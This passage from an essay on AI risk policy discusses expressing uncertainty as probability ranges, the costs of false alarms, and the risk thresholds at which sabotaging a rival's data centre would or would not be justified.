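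*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends giving a range when uncertainty comes more from ignorance than from chance. If a die has a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. A range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure, but it may not settle what to do. If a precaution is worth taking at four in six but not at one in six, somebody still has to decide which end of the range to believe.

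The harm from a false alarm can far exceed the money spent on a monitoring programme. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. A government worried about losing an AI race could cut safety testing, which would make some of the feared disasters more likely.

The kind of sabotage that Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors expect is more dangerous still. Suppose that bombing a rival's data centre would certainly prevent a collapse of the world order, but had a 10% chance of starting a war that did as much damage. The attack would make sense only if the chance of collapse were above 10%. If the bombing had only a 50% chance of preventing the collapse, that threshold would rise to 20%. A 1% risk of collapse is enough to justify inspections and a crisis hotline, but far too low to justify the bombing.
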